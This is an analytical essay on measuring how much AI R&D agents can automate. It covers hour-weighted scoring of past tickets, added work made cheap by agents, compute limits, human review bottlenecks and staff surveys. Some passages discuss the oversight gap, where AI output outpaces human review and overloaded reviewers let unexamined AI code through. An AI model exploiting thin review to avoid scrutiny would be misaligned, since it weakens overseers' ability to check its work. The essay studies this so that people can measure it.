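# Historical work weights and the automated share of AI development when AI labor is cheap

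## Scoring AI agents on past engineering work

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to run commands, edit files and carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step. Companies that develop AI use agents in their own work to fix bugs, write infrastructure code and run experiments. To measure how much of this work agents can do, an evaluator can take jobs that engineers have already finished, give an agent the same starting point for each, and see which ones it completes. Some of those jobs took an engineer twenty minutes and others two weeks, so it makes sense to weight each job by the hours the engineer spent on it.

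The resulting percentage describes work that companies chose to do when engineers had to do it. It may differ from the share of AI development that AI could take over, because cheap agents make other jobs worth doing and so may change the make-up of next year's work.

### Why developers, evaluators and governments want the number

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain why it matters to track how much of AI research and development (R&D) is automated. Automation could speed up AI progress, which would bring the benefits sooner but also the dangerous capabilities, possibly before defenses or safety research are ready for them. It could also widen what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the R&D process needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers can produce code and experiments faster than people can review them,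 and people who stop doing hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. The gap could also shrink, since agents leave detailed logs and may free researchers to spend more time checking. Chan and colleagues want measurements because argument alone can't settle whether the gap will grow or shrink. Companies have to decide whether human review is keeping up, and policymakers have to decide what developers must report and whether to require a minimum level of human involvement.

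The first of the fourteen metrics they propose is AI performance on R&D tasks. They class it as a leading indicator because it bears on what AI systems could do in R&D, whereas headcount or spending would reflect what has already changed. The data are also easy to collect, because companies already publish many such results.

Chan and colleagues list five limits of these evaluations. Benchmarks leave out much of what makes R&D hard, such as ambiguous objectives, long projects and coordination between teams. Tasks from public sources may have leaked into a model's training data. The tests have agents work alone, though in practice people and agents may work together. Scores depend on the details of the set-up. Models can soon reach the top of a benchmark, after which it can measure little further progress. On this account, raw scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far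 off it is.

Building the test from a company's own past work helps with the first two limits, because the tasks are real and are less likely to be in the training data, at least if the developer keeps its own repositories out of it. The other three limits remain. None of the five limits is about changes in the kinds of work people do, although Chan and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the tasks of AI R&D could change over time.

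The number bears on commitments that developers have made. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on safety tests published with the model, Anthropic gives two reasons for placing the model below its risk threshold for automated R&D. The company sees no sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI, and the model is not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. The second reason is partly a claim about how much of their work the model can do, and testing the model on past work is one way to check it. OpenAI has a more direct interest. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that the company has announced reaching its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and is working toward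 an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Outside evaluators want the number because the alternatives are weak. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied on a staff survey. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. It recommended a larger sample, finer answer options, and other sources of evidence. One candidate is the fraction of software engineering tasks a model can solve in the developer's own codebase. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report this fraction because public benchmarks may miss how capable a model is inside the particular systems it can access.

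### From a finished ticket to a score

A work item is one recorded piece of engineering or research work: a ticket, an experiment request, or a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a suite, since superseded, that turns pull requests into tests for AI agents. The evaluator restores the repository to its state before an employee's pull request and gives the agent a prompt describing the change. After the agent edits the files, the evaluator runs hidden unit tests, which are small programs that check the code's behavior. The agent has completed the item if every test for that task passes. People wrote the prompts and the tests, so each item takes some labor to prepare.

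That procedure gives a pass or a fail for each item. To get a share of work, the evaluator also needs the hours each item took, from a time log or an estimate. The score is then

A = Σ(h_i × a_i) / Σh_i

where h_i is the number of engineer hours that item i took, and a_i is 1 if the agent completes the item and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction h_i / Σh_i is the item's historical weight, its share of all the past hours in the suite.

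The choice of weights can greatly change an agent's score. Suppose a suite holds ten one-hour fixes and one forty-hour migration to a new database, and an agent completes all the fixes but fails the migration. The agent scores 91% if every item counts equally (10 of 11 items) and 20% if items are weighted by hours (10 of 50 hours).

A credits an agent with all of a task's hours if it completes the task and none if it doesn't, so it doesn't measure hours saved. An agent that gets nine-tenths of the way through the migration receives no credit, though an engineer might be glad to take over from there. An agent that completes a one-hour fix is credited with the full hour, even if someone then spends twenty minutes reviewing the result.

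A larger example, with invented figures, divides 1,000 hours of past work into four categories. One category is ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. For example, researchers might retrain a model without one of its data sources and compare the two versions.

| Category | Past engineer hours | Share of those hours that agents complete | Hours completed |
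|---|---|---|---|
| Features and infrastructure | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Debugging | 250 | 60% | 150 |
| Tests and tools | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Ablations | 150 | 80% | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 56% | 560 |

The 56% is the average of the four completion rates, weighted by each category's share of past hours: 0.50 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.10 × 90% + 0.15 × 80%. Agents do worst on features and infrastructure, which pull the average down because they carry half the weight. Tests and tools, where agents do best, carry a tenth. Only the completion rates describe the agents, since the weights come from how people chose to spend engineers' time.

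### Two suites from 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic test models on problems from their own past research, and neither suite appears to use the formula above.

OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation consists of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced it in July as part of a new set of tests, after models had begun to reach the top of one older benchmark and a review had found that another contained problems nobody could solve under the test conditions. Unsolvable problems would also distort a score weighted by hours, because all the hours assigned to them would count as failed work.

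GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 78.05%, which OpenAI places below its indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement. The score equals 32 out of 41, so each bug seems to count the same, whether it took a researcher an afternoon or most of a week. Weighting the bugs by hours could change the score a lot. If the 32 solved bugs had taken five hours each and the 9 unsolved ones thirty hours each, the weighted score would be 160 out of 430, or 37%. If every bug had taken about the same time, the score would barely change. Without the hours for each bug, a reader can't tell how much difference weighting would make.

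Anthropic's suite, CoBench, measures the share of solved historical problems at the company for which a model can find the root cause, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system that the company calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic treats a score of 85% as the level at which a model could fully substitute for its research staff. He does not mention any weighting by hours.

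Anthropic left out the past problems that Mythos Preview already solves reliably, so the 62.8% is not a share of all its past problems either. If, for example, it left out half of all the problems and Model 2 can solve every one of those, Model 2's share of the full set would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 62.8%, or about 81%. A score for completed work could be lower, though, because finding the cause of a problem is only part of fixing it.

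A filter like this makes sense for comparing models, since a problem that every model solves doesn't help show which is better. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system that automates this kind of filtering. It generates benchmarks from a software team's own history of code changes and accepts one only if a clearly stronger model passes more tasks than a weaker one, at pass rates where the two can be told apart. The paper acknowledges that a benchmark might pass this check because of quirks in the models used for it. Even if it ranks every model correctly, such a benchmark can be a poor sample of the team's work. Estimating how much of the work agents can do requires keeping the easy tasks, in proportion to the hours they took.

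### From past work to future work

Suppose an evaluator uses a fair sample and accurate hours, and reports that agents complete 56% of past work by hours. The headline "56% of AI development can be automated" would apply that figure to an ongoing activity, although it was measured on a fixed list of finished jobs.

The list may not even represent past work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that passing tests shows only how an agent performs on the sampled tasks under that test set-up. Real workloads also include incident response, abandoned attempts, half-specified requirements and changes whose value appears only weeks later, and few of these leave a ticket with a test attached. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, found a similar mismatch in 4,782 sessions of software engineers working with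 agents in JetBrains programming tools. They studied the third of the sessions in which the user sent at least three messages. Besides requesting code changes, users asked questions about the project, planned, reviewed, refactored and ran things, and switched between these activities within a session. Benchmarks made from recorded issues contain a much narrower range of activities.

Better sampling can fix some of that, but the headline result would still depend on the assumption that future work will have the same mix as past work.

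The work mix is how total work divides among kinds of task. In the example, it is 50% features and infrastructure, 25% debugging, 10% tests and tools, and 15% ablations. This is an old mix, made up of the tasks people chose to do before AI agents were available. The new mix is made up of the tasks people choose to do knowing that agents are available, whether or not an agent does them. For instance, an engineer may still design an experiment by hand, but design a bigger one because an agent will run the fifty variants. Added work is the part of the new mix that people do only because agents made it cheap. A historical suite has no items for added work, because it was too expensive to request when engineers had to do it.

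The 56% will carry over if each category keeps its share of the hours and agents keep completing the same fraction within each one. The second condition will fail as agents improve, but everyone expects that, and a developer can rerun the suite on each new model. Rerunning it does not correct for changes in the categories' shares, because the suite still uses the same 1,000 hours with the same weights, however much the company's work has changed.

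In the example, agents' completion rates range from 40% to 90% depending on the type of work, so their average depends heavily on how the hours are divided among the types. Chan and colleagues suggest that as AI does more of the R&D, people could shift toward verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. The old mix may have included few tickets specifically for this verification.

Engineers' logged hours leave out any task that an agent handles from start to finish. Work can instead be measured in human-equivalent hours, the hours a task would take an engineer without AI, regardless of who does it. The automated share is the fraction of all work that AI does. Its value depends on the unit and the mix of tasks, so a figure like "56% of AI development", given without either, is not well defined.

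How much can historical weights overstate or understate the automated share of future AI development? How could a developer build weights that account for work people will take on only because agents are cheap?

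## Which work is worth doing at human cost and at agent cost

A team takes on a task if it expects the result to be worth more than the task's full cost. Let v be that expected value and c_H the full cost when engineers do the work. A task can end up among the finished tickets only if v > c_H. If agents lower the cost to c_A, every task with a value between c_A and c_H becomes worth doing, and those tasks are the added work.

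In a suite built from past tickets, added work has a historical weight of zero, however many such tasks the team skipped. Statisticians call a sample like this truncated, because cases below a cutoff are missing and nothing in the sample shows how many there were. Drawing tickets at random doesn't help, because the log they come from doesn't contain the skipped tasks.

### Tasks that compete for the same hours

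A task worth more than it costs may still have to wait, because a team has only so many hours. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, models this choice for one worker. There are n separate tasks. Task i has a payoff u_i if the worker spends at least p_i of the available time on it, and no payoff otherwise:

U = Σ u_i × 1{t_i ≥ p_i}, with Σ t_i = 1

Here t_i is the share of time the worker gives to task i, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. A sensible worker ranks the tasks by payoff per hour and works down the list until time runs out. The value of an hour is then the hourly payoff of the last task reached, since any new task would have to displace that one.

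Suppose an engineer has a 40-hour week and three possible tasks: a 20-hour feature worth 100 points, a 19-hour bug fix worth 80 and a 10-hour test suite worth 15. The engineer does the feature and the fix, for 180 points, and the test suite does not appear in the log. An agent then cuts the engineer's time on the suite to one hour. The suite now fits into the week, so a tenfold speed-up on that task raises the week's total by 8%, to 195 points.

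Cunningham likewise says that making new tasks cheap adds much less than speeding up the tasks people already do. He puts the gain from speeding up existing tasks at the full factor of the speed-up, but it is that large only if the worker has more tasks waiting that are worth as much per hour. If an agent halved the time for the feature and the fix, and the test suite were the only other task, the total would again be 195.

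He suspects that language models mostly make new tasks worth doing, as if a Cadillac now cost the same as a Toyota. In one of his examples, a researcher spends five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. Hardly anyone would spend eight hours a day on those reviews, so a work log from before ChatGPT would contain few of them.

Even with a very fast agent, someone has to describe the task and look at the result. Cunningham suggests this takes perhaps 15 minutes per task at minimum. If an engineer's time costs $200 an hour, that comes to $50, so a task worth $30 isn't worth doing however good the agents become.

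### Traces of skipped work

Some skipped work had a ticket that someone later closed or left open. Other work never had one, because people rarely file a request for a tool that would take a month to build and save an hour a week. A finished ticket can also leave out useful work. For example, an engineer might write three tests where thirty would have been better, or a researcher might train each version of a model with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) when five would have shown whether a difference was real or due to chance.

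Dropped tickets are the easiest to study. On GitHub, a site where developers host and discuss code, maintainers can label a ticket "wontfix". In *Deciphering WONTFIX*, Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty (2025) collected 44,376 tickets with this label from the site's most popular projects and read a random sample of 400, including the comments. In 11% of the sample, maintainers considered the request infeasible, too difficult, or not worth the complexity it would add. Another 14% had a workaround and 9% had drawn no interest. The rest had little to do with cost. Of the whole sample, 25% got no real discussion and 15% described a problem specific to one user's set-up, while others were duplicates, concerned a different project or weren't in English.

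Perhaps a tenth of these issues look like work that cheap agents could bring back. Not all of them would return, because an agent can cut the hours a feature takes to write, but the feature still makes the project more complex. Some of the issues with workarounds might also return, since a proper fix could now be worth the effort.

An earlier study, *Won't We Fix this Issue?* (2019), found even less. Only 63 of its issues (9.4%) were real bugs that developers decided not to fix. In 33 of those (52.4%), or about 5% of the sample, the reason was that a fix was impossible or too expensive. When people asked for a new feature, 89% of the issues were closed because the feature already existed or nobody needed it, and cheap labor doesn't make an unneeded feature worth having. Both studies cover open-source projects, where strangers file many of the requests. A company's own engineers probably file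 fewer hopeless requests, so cost could explain a larger share of the closed tickets there.

When developers cut part of the work in a ticket, they sometimes leave a comment in the code, admitting the shortcut and promising to come back to it. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. *PromptDebt* (2025) gives the example of a note to figure out later how to create a system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives. It also cites a finding that machine-learning systems contain 2.1 times as much of this debt as other software, partly because they need frequent experimentation.

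Developers return to much of this work, but slowly. The literature review in *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) cites one study of four projects that found such comments in 2.4% to 31% of files, and another of five projects that found developers eventually removed 74.4% of them on average, after 82 to 613 days. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) reports a lower removal rate of about half. The median comment lasted 401 days in machine-learning projects, 553 days in software built on language models and 776 days in other software.

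These comments show that engineers put off work they thought worth doing, often for more than a year. But the comments can't provide the missing weights. They rarely include the hours the full job would take, and a comment may disappear because someone deleted the file without doing the work. An engineer who writes three tests instead of thirty may leave no comment at all.

Work that nobody ticketed becomes visible only once agents do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes employees using Claude for work that wouldn't otherwise have been done, such as exploratory tools and long-deferred cleanup. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of API errors (failures when software calls the company's service) a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. At 2,000 hours a year and $200 an hour, that is $1.6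 million, which would have been hard to justify for a single class of errors. This is one engineer's estimate, made after the fact, but even if the work had needed only one year, a company might well have left most of the errors unfixed.

### What agents make cheaper

The full cost of a task has four parts: the engineer's time, the computing needed to run an agent's model (inference), the compute for any experiments, and the human time for review and upkeep. Agents mainly cut the engineer's time, and the inference they add can be cheap by comparison. When Anthropic had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, the agents used about $18,000 of compute over 800 hours, or about $22.50 an hour.

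Two invented cases, again with engineers at $200 an hour, show how much the other parts of the cost matter. Writing a test suite takes five hours of engineers' time, including a colleague's review. An agent can write it with $20 of inference, and an engineer then reviews it in half an hour. An ablation has the same labor and inference costs, plus $2,000 of compute to retrain the model whether an engineer or an agent does the work.

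| Cost | Test suite by hand | Test suite with an agent | Ablation by hand | Ablation with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's time, including review | $1,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Agent inference | $0 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Experiment compute | $0 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $1,000 | $120 | $3,000 | $2,120 |

The agent saves $880 on each task, which cuts the cost of the test suite by 88% but the cost of the ablation by only 29%. Labor was a third of the ablation's old cost, so even free labor would have cut the total by a third at most.

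With agents, a test suite is worth writing if its value is at least 12% of what it would have cost by hand. For the ablation, the figure is 71%. A skipped test suite worth $500, half its old cost, becomes worth writing once agents halve the labor cost. A skipped ablation worth $1,500, also half its old cost, never becomes worth running, because the compute alone costs more than that. As agents improve, tests and internal tools should therefore become worthwhile sooner than ablations.

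The number of skipped test suites and ablations that become worth doing depends on how many there are at each value, which nobody has recorded. Suppose the two are equally common and their values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many tasks worth $100 to $200 as $1,000 to $2,000. Then about six times as many test suites as ablations become worth doing. If the values are instead spread evenly in dollars, the numbers are equal, since both thresholds fall by $880. The logarithmic case seems closer to ordinary experience, in which small improvements are far more common than big ones.

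How much cheaper an agent makes a task depends on how much compute the task needs, whatever its type. An ablation on a tiny model that needs $50 of compute falls from $1,050 to $170, or 84%, much as a test suite does. Running the large ablation with five random seeds would cost $11,000 by hand and $10,120 with an agent, a saving of 8%. Agents may therefore lead engineers who skimped on tests to write more of them, but researchers will probably keep skimping on seeds.

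Upkeep somewhat reduces the percentage saved by using agents. If the test suite will need another three hours of repairs over its lifetime that only engineers can do, using agents cuts the total cost from $1,600 to $720, or by 55%.

The test suite and the ablation have the same historical weight in a ticket log because each took five engineer hours. Hours alone don't show that one kind of work is likely to grow much more than the other.

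### How far compute holds back new experiments

Inside a company with a fixed supply of chips, running an ablation means giving up whatever else those chips could have done. If agents let every researcher propose more experiments, competition for the chips increases, and the work that each ablation displaces becomes more valuable. The agents need chips too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

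Researchers might get around this by thinking harder and using less compute. How easily they can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how strongly a company shifts from compute toward labor when labor becomes relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is zero, research needs compute and labor in fixed proportions, so extra labor without extra compute produces nothing. If it is above 1, labor can largely replace compute, for example through more careful experimental design.

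Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. If companies bought much more compute per person whenever compute became cheaper relative to wages, σ is high. The estimate came out at 2.58. Read in the other direction, it implies that if labor became half as expensive relative to compute, a company would use about a sixth as much compute per unit of labor.

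The second model accounts for the growing size of AI models. A result from a small model may not hold for a large one, so the relevant quantity may be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its newest model. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive over time. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two estimates have opposite implications for whether cheap labor can speed up AI research while compute stays fixed. They differ less on the mix of work. If σ is high, researchers with cheap agents will do more design, analysis and small-scale testing for each large experiment. If σ is zero, they can't get more out of the large experiments than the compute budget allows. Cheap labor alone doesn't increase the number of large ablations in either case.

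Even that much rests on only 27 observations in Whitfill and Wu's data, each covering one company in one year. They had no figures on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimates, but they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed a lot over time. They call their results robust, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. Compute was also becoming cheaper relative to labor over the period they studied, whereas agents make labor cheaper relative to compute.

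Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call those findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies run experiments that give teams random amounts of labor and compute, or use AI labor instead of human labor in these experiments to reduce the cost. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for randomized compute budgets.

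Spending figures allow a rougher estimate. In a reply to comments on the paper, Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That makes labor about 41% of the total, or less if the salaries include staff outside research. If agents cut the cost of all that labor by 88%, the total would fall by 36%, which is much closer to the saving on the ablation than to the saving on the test suite. OpenAI's budget has changed a lot since 2024, so this estimate gives only a sense of scale.

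Others expect compute to matter less. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labor can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than inputs can replace one another in other industries. It disputes the view of the research group Epoch AI that experiments and insight probably complement each other in AI research, as inputs do in many other industries. The forum version summarizes the skeptics' view that machine learning is empirical, so past a certain point, having more AI systems write experiments doesn't help if there is no compute to run them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways labor could replace compute. Researchers could extrapolate better from small experiments, use better software to run each experiment with less compute, or turn to approaches that need less compute or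 no experiments.

Some evidence suggests that agents can make experiments cheaper. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made it run 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a real-world speed-up, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at 50% of the hardware's potential can be made at most twice as fast.

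Halving the compute would still lower the ablation's compute cost to $1,000 and its total cost to $1,120, 63% below the original $3,000. An ablation worth $1,500 would then be worth running. So the prediction that ablations return late depends on agents being better at writing experiments than at making them cheap to run, and agents are quickly getting better at making them cheap.

### Review, and how much of the new code reaches users

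Review takes human time even when agents do the work. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and that employees have produced more ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue. Anthropic gives no figures for either problem, but both suggest that some work an agent could do cheaply now goes undone because people lack the time to check it or decide on it.

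*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team with a queue of tasks. It counts the human time for a task given to AI as the review time plus the expected time spent repairing mistakes that review misses. Using AI can relieve an overloaded team only if that total is less than the time the task would take by hand and the team gives AI a large enough share of its tasks. Suppose one agent-written test suite in ten hides a mistake that takes ten hours to fix. The expected human time per suite rises from half an hour to an hour and a half, and the cost rises from $120 to $320. That is still far less than the $1,000 a suite costs by hand, but suites worth between $120 and $320 are again not worth writing.

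A half-hour review costs more than $100 when reviewers are busy, because everything behind it in the queue waits longer. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the reviewers' capacity in use. This factor is 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. The model keeps the flow of incoming tasks constant, whereas added work increases it. The team can respond by turning down the least valuable requests or by checking less. In the model, overloaded reviewers do best by letting more of the AI's output through unexamined. These results are theoretical and have not been tested against data from real teams.

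*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has the best data on what happens to extra code. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compares those who adopted an AI coding tool with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier, so that hidden use of AI in the comparison group wouldn't distort the result. The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete code as the developer types and for interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches.

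| Measure | Code completion | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Developers might adopt new tools when they are busy, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two coding tools without AI. In the long run, commits rose 23% for one and not at all for the other, much smaller effects than for the AI tools. The figure for releases is the least certain in the table, because most developers release nothing in a given period and drop out of the sample. It also varies by tool, from 29% for people who adopted Claude Code to about zero for the other two products.

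Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people have to review and combine the output of each stage before it can enter the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that value, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if people there worked no more than before. If the model is right, most of the extra code waits for people to review and combine it. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) describes a backlog of this kind at one company, where open pull requests on a project rose from three or four to more than 20 and review now takes up about half of a developer's job.

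Added work could produce some of the same pattern. A new test suite, an internal tool or a long-postponed cleanup adds thousands of lines of code and perhaps a pull request, but need not lead to a release. If agents led developers to write many more tests, code would grow faster than releases even if reviewers had spare time. Agents also tend to write longer code than people do, which increases the number of lines but not the number of pull requests. The study doesn't classify the extra code by purpose, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only public projects, which excludes the internal software where most of an AI developer's added work would be.

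The limit on review may not last. Interactive agents raised the number of changed files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts for a tool that only helps write code, which suggests they already help at later stages. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over more of those stages. Their adoption data end in December 2025, and AI systems have since taken on part of the reviewing. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers pull requests in which AI agents both contributed to the code and reviewed it, although people may also have reviewed the changes without leaving a trace in the data. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.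 People or other checks would have to find the rest, so the company can't yet drop human review without accepting more incidents.

Cheaper review would help tests and tools much more than large experiments. If the engineer's review time fell from half an hour to six minutes, the test suite would cost $40 instead of $120, but the ablation would still cost $2,040.

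## How much added work AI developers report

There is no record of the test suites and tools that engineers decided not to build, so a company can estimate added work by asking its staff what they do now that nobody would have done otherwise. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and used an automated tool to classify 200,000 transcripts of employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent (Anthropic, 2025). On average, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, scaled-up projects, and exploratory work that would have cost too much to do by hand.

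### What the 27% measures

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked what percentage of people's current work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", meaning that nobody would have done it. Respondents chose one of five 20-point bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Anthropic doesn't say how it turned the bands into an average. If it used the middle of each band, someone who did no added work counted as 10%, and the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

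The question also didn't specify whether "work" meant time or tasks, which matters a lot when converting the figure into human-equivalent hours. Suppose respondents thought of tasks, and that 27 of every 100 were small fixes that would take 20 minutes each by hand, while the other 73 would take two hours each. Added work is then 9 of 155 human-equivalent hours, or 6%. Suppose instead that they thought of time, and that in every ten hours with Claude they spent 2.7 hours on added tasks that would have taken ten times as long by hand and 7.3 hours on ordinary tasks that would have taken twice as long. Added work is then 27 of 41.6 human-equivalent hours, or 65%.

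The 27% is also a share of Claude-assisted work, not of all work. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, so added work made up about 16% of everything they did, assuming they used the same unit of work to answer both questions and heavy users of Claude didn't report a larger added share than light users. Assisted work can also include work that people did partly themselves, and more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. So the 27% isn't an estimate of the automated share.

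The sample was not random. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from posts in internal chat channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people. Respondents gave their names. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong views on Claude may have been more likely to answer and that its employees may have exaggerated the benefits.

Even a careful respondent would have found the question hard, because an engineer who cleans up a badly structured module can't know whether a colleague would have done it the following year. In the studies of code comments that admit shortcuts, developers eventually removed between half and three-quarters of the comments. Some of what Anthropic's staff counted as added work would therefore probably have been done later without Claude.

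On the other hand, the survey took place when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the company's best models. Agents have improved a lot since then, which has probably made more tasks worth doing. Anthropic wrote about the subject again in June 2026 and gave examples of added work, but no new percentage. The March staff poll it cited covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway.

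Anthropic also looked for added work in Claude Code transcripts and found that 8.6% of tasks were "papercut fixes", small improvements that people say they would normally put off. These ranged from terminal shortcuts to refactoring and tools for visualizing performance. The figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it doesn't show whether the tasks would have been done anyway. People fixed some papercuts before they had agents, and plenty of added work, such as an extra experiment, isn't a papercut, so the 8.6% can't be used to confirm or refute the 27%.

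### Surveys at Microsoft and JetBrains

Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. But 45% of the 331 answers described doing the same work faster. Another 24.2% described work that had been beyond the developer's skill, knowledge or capacity, and 12.7% described tasks the developer could have done but had never started.

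More detailed labels, which could overlap, describe the added work. In 9.7% of answers, developers mentioned getting to postponed work or building personal tools. In 7.9% they mentioned exploring more ideas, and in 6.3% taking on a larger scope or testing more thoroughly. These are shares of people, so a developer who wrote one small script counts as much as one who spends half the week on added work. Only 8.9% of the developers invited took part. Language models sorted the answers into categories, and a researcher who independently sorted 50 of them mostly chose the same ones.

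Some of the work in the 24.2% may not be new to the company. When a back-end engineer uses AI to build a web page, a front-end colleague may be spared a request that would once have had its own ticket. The same difficulty arises in a survey at JetBrains, which makes software development tools. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analyzed 44 descriptions of work that technical staff had done in the past month only because they had a coding agent. The categories overlap:

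| Kind of work | Share of the 44 descriptions |
|---|---|
| Work in unfamiliar code, languages or fields | 36% |
| Tasks otherwise put off or handed to someone else | 25% |
| Prototypes and experiments | 23% |
| Internal tools | 20% |
| Documents and reports | 11% |

Only one of the 44 said that the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. This is weak confirmation because the survey question was about work that wouldn't have happened. The second category also combines two cases that would count differently in a historical suite. A task that someone would otherwise have handed to a colleague probably has counterparts among the old tickets, whereas a task that everyone would have put off may have none. Anthropic's wording was better here because it excluded work that anyone else would have done.

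Some added work will be missing from future records too. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and compared their use of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) with their commits. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, commits were only about 10% higher. Up to about two-fifths of token use didn't vary with the number of commits. That is an upper limit on the use unrelated to commits, because it includes the fixed overhead of using an agent and the tokens used around code that people wrote by hand. The rest could be analysis, abandoned prototypes or waste, none of which would be included in a suite built from next year's merged code.

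Some companies now assign neglected work to agents. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent at Bloomberg that makes small pull requests to deal with leftover to-do notes, outdated comments and dead code. Engineers consider these jobs important but struggle to find time for them. Several of the agent's pull requests led to further tasks, so the agent adds to the backlog as well as reducing it.

### How many hours a skipped job would have taken

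Anthropic has given an estimate in human time for one piece of added work. The supervising engineer estimated that Claude's 800-odd fixes to API errors would have taken a person four years, or 8,000 human-equivalent hours, which is about ten hours per fix.

A suite built from earlier tickets might contain a few similar fixes, from times when one of the errors was bad enough for somebody to deal with it. Those tickets could help test whether agents can fix such errors, but not predict that the company would soon want 800 fixes. Added work can be a familiar kind of work in much larger amounts, in which case the historical completion rate may be roughly right while the weight is far too low.

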